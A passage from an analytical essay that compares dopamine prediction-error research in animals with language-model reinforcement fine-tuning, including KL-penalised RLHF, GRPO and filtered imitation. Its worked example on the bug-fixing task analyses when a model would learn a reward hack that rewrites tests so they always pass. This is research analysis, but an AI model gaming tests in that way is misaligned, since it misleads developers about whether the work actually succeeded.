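with the sum running over all the places s′. Suppose a rat has learned that M is 0.5 for the food box if it turns left and 0.1 if it turns right. Food worth 5 then appears in the box. Turning left is immediately worth 2.5 and turning right 0.5, although the rat has never found food after either turn. This is latent learning in two lines of arithmetic. But M depends on how the rat has been behaving. If it never went near the box while exploring, the entry for the box is zero, and food there adds nothing to the value of either turn until it has explored further.

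Reward is one of the main influences on where an animal goes and what it pays attention to. Aslin and Saffran note that statistical learning can happen without deliberate attention but is faster with it. Suppose the grandmother who laughed when the child said "damn" speaks Welsh. The laughter is a reward, so the child seeks her out more often, hears more Welsh and learns a good deal of it just by listening. The child would be learning Welsh by prediction, but reward would have affected how much of it she heard.

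A language model has no such influence on its pretraining. Its developers choose the text, and the model's output doesn't affect which document comes next. This difference counts against premise 4, the claim that each kind of learning has the same role in people as in models.

### Knowledge, motives and the missing percentage

Nearly all of this evidence concerns what animals and people know or perceive. Ten days of exposure made it easier for mice to tell two corridors apart, but water determined which one they learned to lick in. Tolman and Honzik's rats may have learned the maze without food, but they were already hungry when they entered it. These results are therefore compatible with shard theory, in which values form through reward. None of these experiments tested whether people also acquire values by predicting others.

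No study has measured what percentage of learning in a whole brain is predictive, and it is hard to see how one could. Zhong and colleagues say that unrewarded exposure "mostly" reproduced the changes in trained mice, but they are describing only the visual cortex. Yang and colleagues report prediction's share of what four small models, one of them untrained, could explain together.

Learning with and without reward also overlap in the brain. Studies of statistical learning have found activity in the striatum, which is central to reward learning, and dopamine takes part in some learning without reward. Conversely, O'Reilly cites recent evidence that signals such as dopamine help change synapses in the neocortex while the animal waits for a reward.

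Even a complete record of every synaptic change would leave the division of learning between prediction and reward partly arbitrary. The child's Welsh could be credited to prediction, which corrected her errors, or to reward, which was why she was in the room.

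## Dopamine signals for reward, sensory and action prediction errors

Dopamine is the brain's best-known reinforcement signal, but experiments over the past decade suggest that it also responds to errors that have nothing to do with reward. If so, researchers can't work out how much of the child's Welsh came from reinforcement by blocking dopamine and seeing what learning stops, because some of that learning could be predictive.

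The child who says "damn" can make three kinds of prediction error, and only the first involves a reward. If she expects her grandmother to ignore her but her grandmother laughs, the outcome is better than she predicted, which is a reward prediction error. If she expects her father to say "damn" when he drops a plate but he says "oops", she has made a sensory prediction error, even though neither word is better for her. If she says "oops" at a spill, where she nearly always says "damn", the difference between what she did and what she usually does is an action prediction error.

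### The temporal-difference error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) gave the classical account, which matched recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons to an algorithm called temporal-difference learning. In one task, a monkey learned to touch a lever when a small light came on to receive a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days of training, they fired in response to the light instead of the juice. If the juice didn't come, their firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due.

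The algorithm produces the same pattern. It keeps an estimate, V, of how much reward is still to come from each moment onwards, and corrects the estimate with the error

δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward received now, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less. The learner adds a fraction of δ to V(current). V(current) serves much the same purpose as the baseline b in the policy gradient, but it is specific to the moment, and the error also includes reward the learner still expects.

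Suppose the juice is worth 1, there is no discounting (γ = 1), and the learner corrects V by half of each error. The value of the time before the light stays at 0, because the light comes unpredictably.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | V(light) after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 − 0 = 0.75 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 | 0.875 |

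After three trials, most of the error has moved from the juice to the light. If the juice doesn't come on the fourth trial, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, which corresponds to the dip in firing.

The account also explains blocking. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a sound, rats learn almost nothing about the sound, because the food no longer produces an error. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate genetically modified dopamine neurons in rats. The rats then learned about the cue that would otherwise have been blocked. This is good evidence that a burst of dopamine can cause learning rather than just accompany it.

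Some findings already fitted the prediction-error account less well in 1997. Only 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons responded in the way described, and new stimuli activated them for a few presentations even without reward. The error is also a single number, with no information about what was surprising. Schultz and colleagues warned that an animal guided only by this signal might learn to approach food when it was thirsty. They suggested that other brain structures process the details.

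### Sensory preconditioning

Sensory preconditioning is a procedure for testing whether an animal has learned that one neutral event follows another. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, ran it with rats and four sounds (a tone, a siren, a clicker and white noise) in three stages:

1. The rats heard sound A followed immediately by sound B, and sound C followed immediately by sound D. No food came with any of them.
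2. The rats heard B followed by two sucrose pellets, and D followed by nothing. They did not hear A or C.
3. The rats heard A and C, each without food.

Food never followed A, so a rat that spends more time in the food port during A than during C must have learned in the first stage that A leads to B.

Temporal-difference learning can't produce this result if it stores only values. In the first stage there is no reward and every value is zero, so the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 each time. In the second stage V(B) rises, but V(A) stays at zero because the rat never hears A. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, explain that such a learner would first have to experience A leading to the now valuable B. Animals that pass the test have not had that experience. Gershman (2017) listed the response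 of dopamine neurons in this procedure as a puzzle, since in theory their error should be zero.

Costa and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor and optical fibres to measure dopamine release in 14 rats, in two parts of the striatum: the nucleus accumbens, near the bottom, and the dorsomedial striatum, higher up. At first all four sounds produced a peak of dopamine. The peaks shrank over 12 presentations of each pair, but those for B and D, which the rats could predict from the sound before, shrank faster and further than those for A and C. The decline shared by all four could simply mean that the sounds were no longer new.

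Two further tests separated prediction from novelty. With five other rats, the researchers reversed the order of the sounds after two days, so that B came before A and D before C. The response to B and D in the nucleus accumbens returned immediately, although the rats had heard both sounds many times. With another six rats, they swapped the second sounds, so that D followed A and B followed C. Every sound was familiar and in its usual position, but the response to B and D increased again, building up over a few seconds. The rats had evidently learned both that a second sound was coming and which one to expect.

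The same recording sites showed the classical pattern in the second stage. As training went on, the response to the pellets fell and the response to B rose, more clearly in the nucleus accumbens than in the dorsomedial striatum. So these dopamine fibres were in the part of the brain where the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest, and weren't obscure fibres with a special function.

In the third stage, six control rats went to the food port more during A than during C, as expected, but their dopamine responses to the two sounds did not differ, although earlier recordings from dopamine neurons had found more firing to A. In the other eight rats, the researchers temporarily silenced the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that animals need for this sort of inference. These rats did not favour A over C, though they still favoured B over D, and their dopamine response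 to A was smaller than the control rats'. The dopamine signal, long associated with reward, therefore seems to draw on what the cortex has learned about which events go together.

Recordings can't establish that the dopamine caused the rats to learn the pairs. Earlier experiments had shown that activating or inhibiting dopamine neurons affects learning in a similar task, and that blocking dopamine receptors with drugs disrupts it. Those experiments left open whether dopamine carries a prediction error or is just a chemical the brain needs to learn. The recordings make it more likely that dopamine carries a prediction error.

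Two other experiments manipulated dopamine. Kutlu et al. (2022) raised or lowered mice's dopamine response to a neutral cue while they were getting used to it, and this changed how well they later learned about the cue. Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022), in *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, gave the reward before the cue. Inhibiting dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue prevented the animals from learning what they normally would about the pair.

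If dopamine helps an animal learn specific facts, the brain needs information about which prediction was wrong. In *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019) looked for that information by switching rats between grape and tropical punch Kool-Aid, which the rats liked equally. Dopamine neurons fired more after a switch in either direction. The pattern across 30 neurons distinguished the two flavours, although no single neuron did. This was true only in the early trials after a switch, while the flavour was still a surprise. In brain scans of people who had smelled an unexpected sweet or savoury food, the smell could be identified from midbrain activity about 63 per cent of the time.

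However, *Neural Representation of Costs and Rewards in Decision Making*, a review, describes an experiment that gives a reason not to assume that every surprise releases dopamine. Monkeys usually got either one or three drops of juice, with equal probability. They therefore expected two drops on average but rarely got exactly two, so two drops were surprising without being better or worse than expected. The researchers found a response to this neutral surprise in the lateral prefrontal cortex, but not in the striatum or in the midbrain area that supplies much of the striatum's dopamine. The surprise was about an amount of reward, though, which may differ from a surprise about which sound comes next.

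### The action prediction error

A habit can persist when the reward that started it has gone. One explanation is that repetition itself strengthens an action. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that appears to do this. In its simplest form, the error is

action prediction error = 1 − P(action taken | situation)

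If a mouse goes left after half of the high-pitched sounds, its action prediction error when it goes left is 0.5. Once it goes left 95 per cent of the time, the error is 0.05. Next-token training uses the same quantity, one minus the predicted probability, to raise the score of the word that came next. Unlike the language model, the mouse learns from its own behaviour, so in effect it imitates itself.

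The signal appeared in the tail of the striatum, which is its rear part. Each mouse poked its nose into a central port, heard a burst of mostly high or mostly low tones, and chose a port on the left or right for a reward. In the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, dopamine mainly followed the outcome. In the tail, dopamine rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and the reward hardly affected it.

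The size of this movement signal depended on how predictable the movement was. It fell as the mice learned the task, and changes in their speed and turning did not explain this. It was also smaller when a mouse had made the same choice the time before, after the same sound. The signal grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, even though the mice were making a familiar movement. Giving more or less reward than usual did not significantly change the signal.

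Greenstreet and colleagues destroyed the striatal tail in some mice before training. These mice learned more slowly than controls and never did as well. Removing only the dopamine neurons that reach the tail had a similar effect. In other mice, the researchers used light to release extra dopamine in the tail as the animal made one of the choices. Over the session, the mouse became more likely to make that choice after the same kind of sound. It was no more likely to do so on the stimulated trials themselves, so the dopamine seems to have affected learning rather than the movement in progress.

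The extra dopamine does not seem to have acted as a reward. Mice showed no preference for a place where they received it, and releasing it when they learned the outcome of a choice had no effect. When mice could choose freely between ports, with no sound to guide them, stimulating the tail did not bias them, whereas stimulating the ventral striatum drew them to the port paired with stimulation. After the tail naturally released more dopamine, a mouse was more likely to make the same choice again, and it followed a more similar path.

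In the researchers' computer model, a learner with only this signal started by choosing at random and continued to do so, because the signal strengthened left and right choices equally. When the model also had a reward prediction error, it learned faster than it did from reward alone. Reward first made the correct choice more common, and repetition then strengthened it further. The results in mice were consistent with this sequence. Silencing neurons in the tail had no significant effect early in training, but it increasingly disrupted the mice's choices once they were getting more than about 65 per cent right.

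The tail also releases dopamine in response to threats such as puffs of air, perhaps from a separate group of neurons. The researchers excluded eight mice because their recordings showed responses to reward, which nobody had observed in the tail. Misplaced fibres are a reasonable explanation, since the researchers found such responses just in front of the tail. But excluding these mice means that the claim that the tail does not respond to reward depends partly on earlier studies, and the stimulation experiments are better evidence for it.

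The action prediction error partly fits both reinforcement and predictive learning. It makes behaviour more likely, as reinforcement does, but without a reward score. It also corrects a prediction, though one about the animal's own behaviour. If the child's family stops laughing at "damn", she may go on saying it because she has said it so often. Laughter would have started the habit, but something closer to prediction would be maintaining it.

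### What dopamine might encode

One reading is that dopamine carries a general prediction error, of which reward is only one part. Geoffrey Schoenbaum, Samuel Gershman and others have developed it, and Stalnaker and colleagues, who include both, describe value errors as a special case of a more general function. The successor representation, the table M of what an animal expects to happen after each state, shows how this could work. Russek and colleagues explain that an error of the temporal-difference kind can train such a table. For one possible future event s′, the error is

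δ(s′) = (1 if s′ has just happened, otherwise 0) + γM(next, s′) − M(current, s′)

This is the classical formula with an event in place of the reward. If A leads to B three times, with the settings from the juice example, the errors at B are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 in turn, and M(A, B) ends at 0.875. Suppose the rat then learns that B brings pellets worth 2. The value of A becomes 0.875 × 2 = 1.75 without any further experience of A, while the value of C stays at 0. The rat would therefore go to the food port during A, as real rats do.

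The general reading explains the results with neutral sounds well, but it can fit almost any result unless its supporters say in advance which features matter in which part of the brain. The result from the monkeys that were surprised by two drops of juice is hard to reconcile with it, at least if it covers every kind of surprise.

A more conservative reading keeps the reward prediction error but gives it richer inputs. *Updating dopamine reward signals* (Schultz, 2013) argues that dopamine neurons respond mainly to reward, and that merely noticeable events have little effect when experimenters use proper controls. Newer models give dopamine neurons several value estimates in parallel, so an unexpected change from grape to punch could produce an error in one of them even if the total value stays the same. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*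 models dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum as reflecting the reward minus what the stimulus alone predicted, ignoring the animal's other reasons for expecting reward.

Neutral sounds are harder for these models to explain, because the sounds have no value in any of the parallel estimates. One possible defence is that new information is itself a small reward. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to sound A should then have grown as A came to predict a rewarding sound B, and it didn't. A novelty bonus would avoid this objection because it wears off, but it wouldn't explain why the response to B returned when the order was reversed, since B was no longer new.

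Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, think that animals learn largely by looking backwards. When something important happens, such as a reward, the animal checks its memory for what came before more often than chance would predict. It then converts the answer into a forecast with Bayes' rule:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) ÷ P(cue)

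Suppose a light comes on in 10 of 100 short periods, juice comes in 8, and the light always precedes the juice. The probability that the light came before a given juice delivery, P(cue | reward), is 1, far above the light's base rate of 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that juice will follow the light is 1 × 0.08 ÷ 0.1 = 0.8. On this account, dopamine signals that an event's causes are worth learning.

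Jeong and colleagues compared the two theories in 11 tests on mice, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. In the simplest test, mice that had never taken part in an experiment got drops of sugar water at random times, about 12 seconds apart on average. The dopamine response grew with experience in every mouse, although they drank eagerly from the start. A reward prediction error should instead be largest for the first drops, which are the least expected. In another test, one cue led to a second cue and then to a reward, and the researchers suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward. All the mice learned the sequence, although the researchers' temporal-difference model predicted that they would learn nothing.

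Jeong and colleagues also tested whether the error moves backwards in time. The juice example has only one step between light and juice, but a model that divides the delay into many steps predicts a bump of dopamine that slides from the reward to the cue. The researchers saw the response at the cue grow in place, with no sliding bump. Another group had reported a gradual shift the same year, so this result is disputed. Jeong and colleagues also concede that a temporal-difference model with different assumptions about how animals divide up time might fit their data.

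*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that mice learn more from each reward when rewards are further apart, in proportion to the gap. The total learned over a fixed period therefore does not depend on the number of rewards, which is hard to explain with models that learn a fixed fraction per trial. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken a cue's association with reward more when they arrive without any cue than when another cue precedes them. They interpreted this as evidence for forward prediction over the retrospective theory. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that animals may treat the two cues as partly the same, which would protect the original association.

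In their May 2026 historical review, Dudhabhate and Costa say the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors is probably one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. They think researchers can adjust the classical model to explain much of what doesn't fit it, including dopamine that ramps up as an animal approaches an expected reward. But it seems impossible to them to reconcile the model with learning that happens without any reinforcement. They expect the temporal-difference framework to be either much improved or abandoned, but don't say which. Costa led the experiments with neutral sounds, so the review's judgment is not impartial. It seems safe to say that dopamine often behaves like a reward prediction error, and that this description leaves out some of what it does.

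### The share of reinforcement in the brain

Counting all dopamine-dependent learning as reinforcement would therefore overstate reinforcement's share. Suppose a drug that blocks dopamine receptors prevented 40 per cent of what a rat would otherwise have learned in a week. Some of the lost learning might involve no reward, such as learning that sound B follows sound A, and some might be habits strengthened through repetition. Similarly, the unrewarded learning in mouse visual cortex would not be reinforcement even if it turned out to need dopamine.

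In *Brain-AI convergence*, Ohmae and Ohmae (2026) argue that the neocortex and the cerebellum both learn from prediction errors, and note that together they contain more than 99 per cent of the brain's cells. But a small group of cells can influence a great many others, so these counts don't show that less than 1 per cent of learning is reinforcement.

The more conservative reading would reduce the overstatement but not remove it, because even if every dopamine signal in the nucleus accumbens is some form of reward prediction error, the signal in the tail of the striatum appears not to be. The division is even less clear under the retrospective theory, in which a reward prompts the animal to learn a fact about the world, namely which events come before which.

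Changing the reward and seeing whether the animal learns something different would be more informative. If the grandmother stopped laughing and the child still learned to expect "damn" when a plate broke, that expectation would not depend on her laughter, whatever chemical helped form it. This test could show whether a particular thing an animal or a child has learned depends on reward, but not what percentage of the whole brain's learning does.

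## Reinforcement fine-tuning as an update of a predictive model

Prediction and reward are hard to separate in a brain partly because nobody knows exactly what the brain is optimising. Developers of language models write down the formula that training optimises. For one common form of reinforcement, this formula implies that the best result is the starting model with the probability of each answer scaled up or down according to its reward. On this description, reinforcement reweights what the model learned from text rather than replacing it. How close the result stays to the starting model depends on the weight developers give to a penalty for departing from it, and many now set that weight to zero.

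### The best trade-off between reward and drift

With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, developers who use RLHF maximise

average reward − β × KL(π, π0)

Here π0 is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β is the price of drift. The KL divergence measures the drift:

KL(π, π0) = Σ π(x) log [π(x) / π0(x)]

The sum runs over all possible answers x. It is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise.

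Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that exactly one distribution maximises this objective:

π*(x) = π0(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The reward for answer x is r(x), and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm of the KL term, and the objective becomes

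−β Σ π(x) log [π(x) / (π0(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

The denominator is Z × π*(x), so this equals

β log Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second term is never positive, and it is zero only when π matches π*. Maximising reward with this penalty is therefore the same as trying to match the target distribution π*.

The target has the form of Bayes' rule. The starting model supplies the prior (the probabilities before the evidence), exp(r(x)/β) acts as the likelihood (how well the evidence fits each answer), and π* is the posterior (the updated probabilities). Korbak and colleagues give a case where this is literally true. If the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β is 1, then π* is the starting model's distribution over texts, given that the text is inoffensive.

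For most rewards, the Bayesian interpretation is looser, because no fact about the world determines how strong the evidence is. The developer sets its strength by choosing β. Halving β squares exp(r(x)/β), which has the same effect as counting the same evidence twice. That would be a mistake in ordinary statistical inference, but here it is only a choice of setting.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, safety researchers Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) build on this reading. They treat a language model as a predictor of the world, and reinforcement with a KL penalty, like prompting, as a way to get its prediction under some condition. They are unsure, however, that this is the best way to understand models trained with RLHF.

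The equivalence can also be used to approximate π* without changing the language model's weights. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) does this by running several attempts at a task in parallel, dropping those that a separately trained network rates as unpromising, and copying the others. On three benchmarks, covering online shopping, science experiments and crafting in a game, this beat prompting alone. With enough computation, it also beat training by GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement algorithm that scores each rollout against others for the same prompt. In those tasks, at least, selecting from the model's existing behaviour achieved much of what reinforcement would have.

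### A three-answer example

Suppose a model has to fix a bug so that a program passes its tests, and it can give three kinds of answer. The starting model gives an honest success, which fixes the bug, with probability 0.10. It gives an honest failure, which leaves the bug in place, with probability 0.899. It gives a reward hack, which scores well in a way the designers did not intend, with probability 0.001. Here the reward hack rewrites the tests so that they always pass.

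If the success and the hack both score 1, the failure scores 0 and β is 0.1, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the success and the hack by exp(10), or about 22,026, and leaves that of the failure unchanged. The weights are then about 2,202.6 for the success, 22.0 for the hack and 0.9 for the failure. Dividing each weight by their total gives the success a probability of about 99 per cent and the hack about 1 per cent.

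The hack may also score higher than the honest fix. If the score includes a 0.2 penalty for long answers, and only the honest fix is long, a successful honest fix scores 0.8 and a successful hack scores 1.

| | Starting model | Equal scores, β = 0.1 | Success scores 0.8, β = 0.1 | Success scores 0.8, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 10% | 99.0% | 92.9% | 0.5% |
| Honest failure | 89.9% | 0.04% | 0.3% | almost 0 |
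| Reward hack | 0.1% | 1.0% | 6.9% | 99.5% |
| Success : hack | 100 : 1 | 100 : 1 | 13.5 : 1 | 1 : 220 |

The ratio in the last row follows from dividing one answer's formula by the other's, which removes Z:

π*(success) / π*(hack) = [π0(success) / π0(hack)] × exp[(r(success) − r(hack)) / β]

If the honest success and the hack have equal scores, the exponential is 1, so the ratio stays at 100 to 1 whatever the value of β. If the hack scores 0.2 higher, the honest success remains more likely only if this gap is smaller than β times the natural logarithm of the starting ratio. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the hack becomes more likely once β falls below about 0.043.

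The penalty for putting all the probability on an answer that originally had probability p is β × (−log p). At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.23 for the honest success and 0.69 for the hack, which leaves 0.57 and 0.31 after subtracting it from the reward. At β = 0.02, the penalties fall to 0.05 and 0.14, which leaves 0.75 for the honest success and 0.86 for the hack. The hack has the higher reward in both cases, but its advantage exceeds its extra penalty only at the smaller β.

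The prior therefore protects best against the hack when the hack and the honest answer score the same. It gives some protection when the hack scores slightly higher, and little when the difference is large compared with β. Even with equal scores, the prior preserves only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so the hack can still become more common. Here it rose from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, because it gained its share of the probability that the failures lost.

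Protection also depends on the starting model's ability to do the task. On a harder bug, the honest success might have a starting probability of only 0.0001 while the hack stays at 0.001. The hack is then 10 times as likely under the prior, and with equal scores and a small β the trained model hacks about 91 per cent of the time. A model that learned honest habits from human text could still end up hacking on such a task because it so rarely finds an honest solution.

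Researchers who want varied answers see this protection as a defect. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that among equally rewarded answers, correct ones that start out rare stay rare at any β. Their remedy raises the reward of high-scoring answers that the starting model seldom gives, so that all high-scoring answers become equally likely. In the bug example, the hack scores the same as the honest fix, so this remedy would raise the hack to about half of all answers.

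### The optimum and the path of training

The theorem describes where training would end with a perfect optimiser and a model that could represent any distribution, neither of which exists in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows how far the actual result can differ from the theoretical one when rewards are 0 or 1. As β approaches zero, the theoretical optimum approaches the starting model with all wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the correct ones unchanged. At exactly zero, every distribution over correct answers ties for best, so among these, a model that always hacks has the same average score as one that never does.

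To see what an optimiser does at small β, Dymetman trained a tiny model that generates sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence passes if its first and last symbols match, which 9 of the 27 possible sequences do. The model's prediction of each symbol depended only on the previous one, so it could not learn this rule exactly. At β = 0.2, it put 97 per cent of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one symbol, and at β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The starting model, filtered to keep only passing sequences, would have spread its probability over all nine.

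A less restricted model, which could represent the right answer, also collapsed when it was trained from the starting model with a small β. Training from a solution found with a larger β reduced the problem. These are toy models, but the results undermine the assumption that a small KL penalty will preserve ratios. A model that can't match the target may end up producing whatever it can produce most reliably, which could be a hack that works the same way on every task.

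The path can also help the honest answer. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simple learner that chooses among fixed outcomes and maximises average reward without a KL penalty. For two outcomes i and j,

rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i × a_i − p_j × a_j

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average reward. In the bug example with equal scores, the average reward starts at 0.101, so a is 0.899 for both the success and the hack. The push on the success is 0.10 × 0.899, or about 0.09, and the push on the hack is about 0.0009. The success pulls ahead because the model tries it more often. Following the equation until failures fall to 1 per cent gives a ratio of roughly 3,000 to 1, which is much better than the 100 to 1 in the theorem.

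Even if the honest success scores 0.8, it gets the larger push at first, about 0.07 compared with 0.0009 for the hack. The hack catches up slowly, and only after the failures have nearly disappeared. A training run might well stop before then. On the harder bug, however, the hack is more common than the honest success, so the same tendency favours the hack. The equation also leaves out generalisation. A real model uses the same weights for every task, so a hack that is rewarded on one task can become more likely on others.

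Sinha and colleagues see this rich-get-richer effect as a flaw and correct it by dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability. Each outcome's probability then becomes proportional to its reward. With equal scores, the hack would again have half of the probability.

### Recipes without a KL penalty

The Bayesian reading requires the KL term, but not all recipes for reinforcement with verifiable rewards include it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps a penalty for drifting from the frozen starting model, and *Advantage Matching* (2026) bases a new method on the KL-regularised optimum. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) and *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)* (2026) omit the KL term from their GRPO objectives.

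*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a KL weight of only 0.001 when training a language model on school mathematics problems. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a prior ratio of 100 to 1 then offsets a reward gap of less than 0.005. Even with that prior ratio in favour of an honest success that scored 0.99, a hack that scored 1 would end up about 220 times as likely, the same margin as in the table. In other experiments, which trained models from scratch, the paper penalises drift from the version of the model that wrote the latest rollouts. This penalty limits the change at each step, but over many steps the model can still move a long way from where it started.

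Developers have reason to weaken the penalty when the starting model is bad at the task, because a strong penalty then limits how much the model improves. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tests penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.3 on a small model and compares them with a method that replays past correct solutions. On a task called PantryPlan, the strongest penalty kept the answers varied and gave a 0.825 chance of at least one success in eight attempts, slightly above replay's 0.797. On another task, MathIR, the same penalty held that chance down to 0.207, while replay reached 0.816.

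Two more technical details make the theorem fit actual training less closely. As *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes, nobody can compute the KL divergence of a language model exactly, so training programs estimate it from samples, in several different ways. GRPO also divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group, which changes the effective size of the reward during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) derives a formula for GRPO's optimum that depends on the previous version of the model and its success rate as well as the starting model.

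Without the penalty, the optimum depends only on the rewards. If the honest success scores 0.8 and the hack scores 1, the best policy is to hack every time, whether the starting model did so once in a thousand attempts or once in a billion. The starting model still affects training, because reinforcement can't reward an answer that never comes up. A hack with a probability of one in a billion probably won't appear in a million rollouts, unless training on other tasks makes it more likely. Learning from its own samples also tends to keep a model near its starting point, which may be why reinforcement causes less forgetting than fine-tuning on outside text. But without the penalty, nothing in the objective enforces this.

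Korbak and colleagues concluded in 2022 that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models. They argued that reward without a KL penalty makes models degenerate, whereas matching a target distribution works well even without reinforcement, so the matching must explain why fine-tuning succeeds. Their claim about degeneration now looks too strong, because training without the penalty often makes outputs less varied but has also produced models that are better at mathematics. Describing those models as Bayesian updates of their starting models is at best an approximation.

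### Filtered imitation

Some reinforcement is almost the same as imitation. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and there is no baseline, only successful rollouts change the model, so the policy gradient amounts to rejection sampling, or filtered imitation.

In the bug example, 1,000 rollouts would contain about 100 honest successes, 899 failures and one hack. A developer who discards the failures and trains the model to imitate the other 101 rollouts gets, at best, a model that succeeds honestly 99 per cent of the time and hacks 1 per cent. Training on reward with a KL penalty has the same optimum here as β approaches zero.

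The resemblance extends to the full GRPO update, including its KL term, which *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) rewrites as supervised fine-tuning that weights each token separately and omits some. The important difference, as with the basic policy gradient, is that the weights can be negative. GRPO also draws new rollouts as the model changes, whereas a developer can run filtered imitation once on a fixed set.

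Repeated filtering can erode a prior just as a smaller β does. Suppose the tests are unreliable and reject one honest success in five, but never reject the hack. After one round of filtering and imitation, the ratio of honest successes to hacks falls from 100 to 1 to 80 to 1. After two rounds it is 64 to 1, and after 21 rounds the hack is more common. Each round is only next-token training on text the model wrote itself, so a developer might reasonably record all 21 as supervised fine-tuning. But the rounds change the model as selection by reward would, and the number of rounds matters more to the result than what the loss is called.

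### Rewards for predicting text

Two methods from 2025 blur the boundary in the opposite direction, by using reinforcement to make a model better at predicting text. In RLP, which Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) describe in *RLP*, the model writes a passage of reasoning before it predicts the next token of an ordinary document. The reward is

log p(next token | text so far, reasoning) − log p(next token | text so far)

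The second probability comes from a slowly updated copy of the model that predicts without reasoning. If the copy gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for", and some reasoning raises it to 0.66, the reward is log(0.66/0.44), or about 0.41. If the reasoning lowered the probability to 0.22, the reward would be −0.69. The model writes several passages of reasoning for each prediction, and the update makes those with higher rewards more likely. On average, the reward equals the reduction in next-token loss due to the reasoning.

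Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to a model with 1.7 billion weights, and its average score on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3 to 36.0 per cent. Ordinary next-token training on the same text raised it to 30.9 per cent. RLP uses much more computation per token, so in a separate comparison they used 35 times as much text for ordinary training to equalise computation. RLP still scored higher, at 43.4 per cent compared with 38.0 per cent.

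RLP raised the average score of a model with 12 billion weights from 42.8 to 61.3 per cent. After both versions went through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement with verifiable rewards, the scores were 68.1 with RLP and 65.3 without. The lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8, although the paper describes the gains as compounding. Later training evidently gave the version without RLP much of the same improvement. The best results on the smaller model also came without a KL penalty.

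*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for predicting whole sentences. The model reasons about a passage and then predicts the next sentence, or fills in a missing sentence using the text on both sides. A second language model compares the prediction with the real text and gives a reward of 1 if the meaning matches, even if the wording differs, and 0 if it doesn't. This rewards the model for predicting what the author meant, to the extent that the second model judges meaning correctly.

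Li and colleagues first gave a 4-billion-weight model some supervised fine-tuning so that it could follow the instructions. The new training then raised its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 31.3 to 39.4 per cent, and its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from 20.6 to 27.2. Reinforcement with verifiable rewards afterwards brought the AIME score to 29.9, compared with 27.6 for a model that skipped the new training. The baseline for the first two gains had no further training on the text, so those figures don't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of more data. They also trained without a KL penalty.

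Both methods are hard to classify as either prediction or reinforcement, somewhat like a dopamine signal for an unexpected sound. The information about what is correct comes from text, as in predictive learning, but training changes the weights using a reward for the model's own output. An estimate of reinforcement's share of learning could therefore count the whole stage or none of it, depending on whether it is based on how the weights change or where the information comes from.

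A model's reasoning may matter more than its predictions for the values it inherits from people. Ordinary pretraining on human text pushes everything the model writes towards what people wrote. In these two methods, the documents supply the right continuation but not the reasoning that should lead to it, and the reward reinforces any reasoning that helps the model predict that continuation. A model could therefore get better at predicting what people write while its reasoning became less like theirs.

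## From predicting other people to sharing their values

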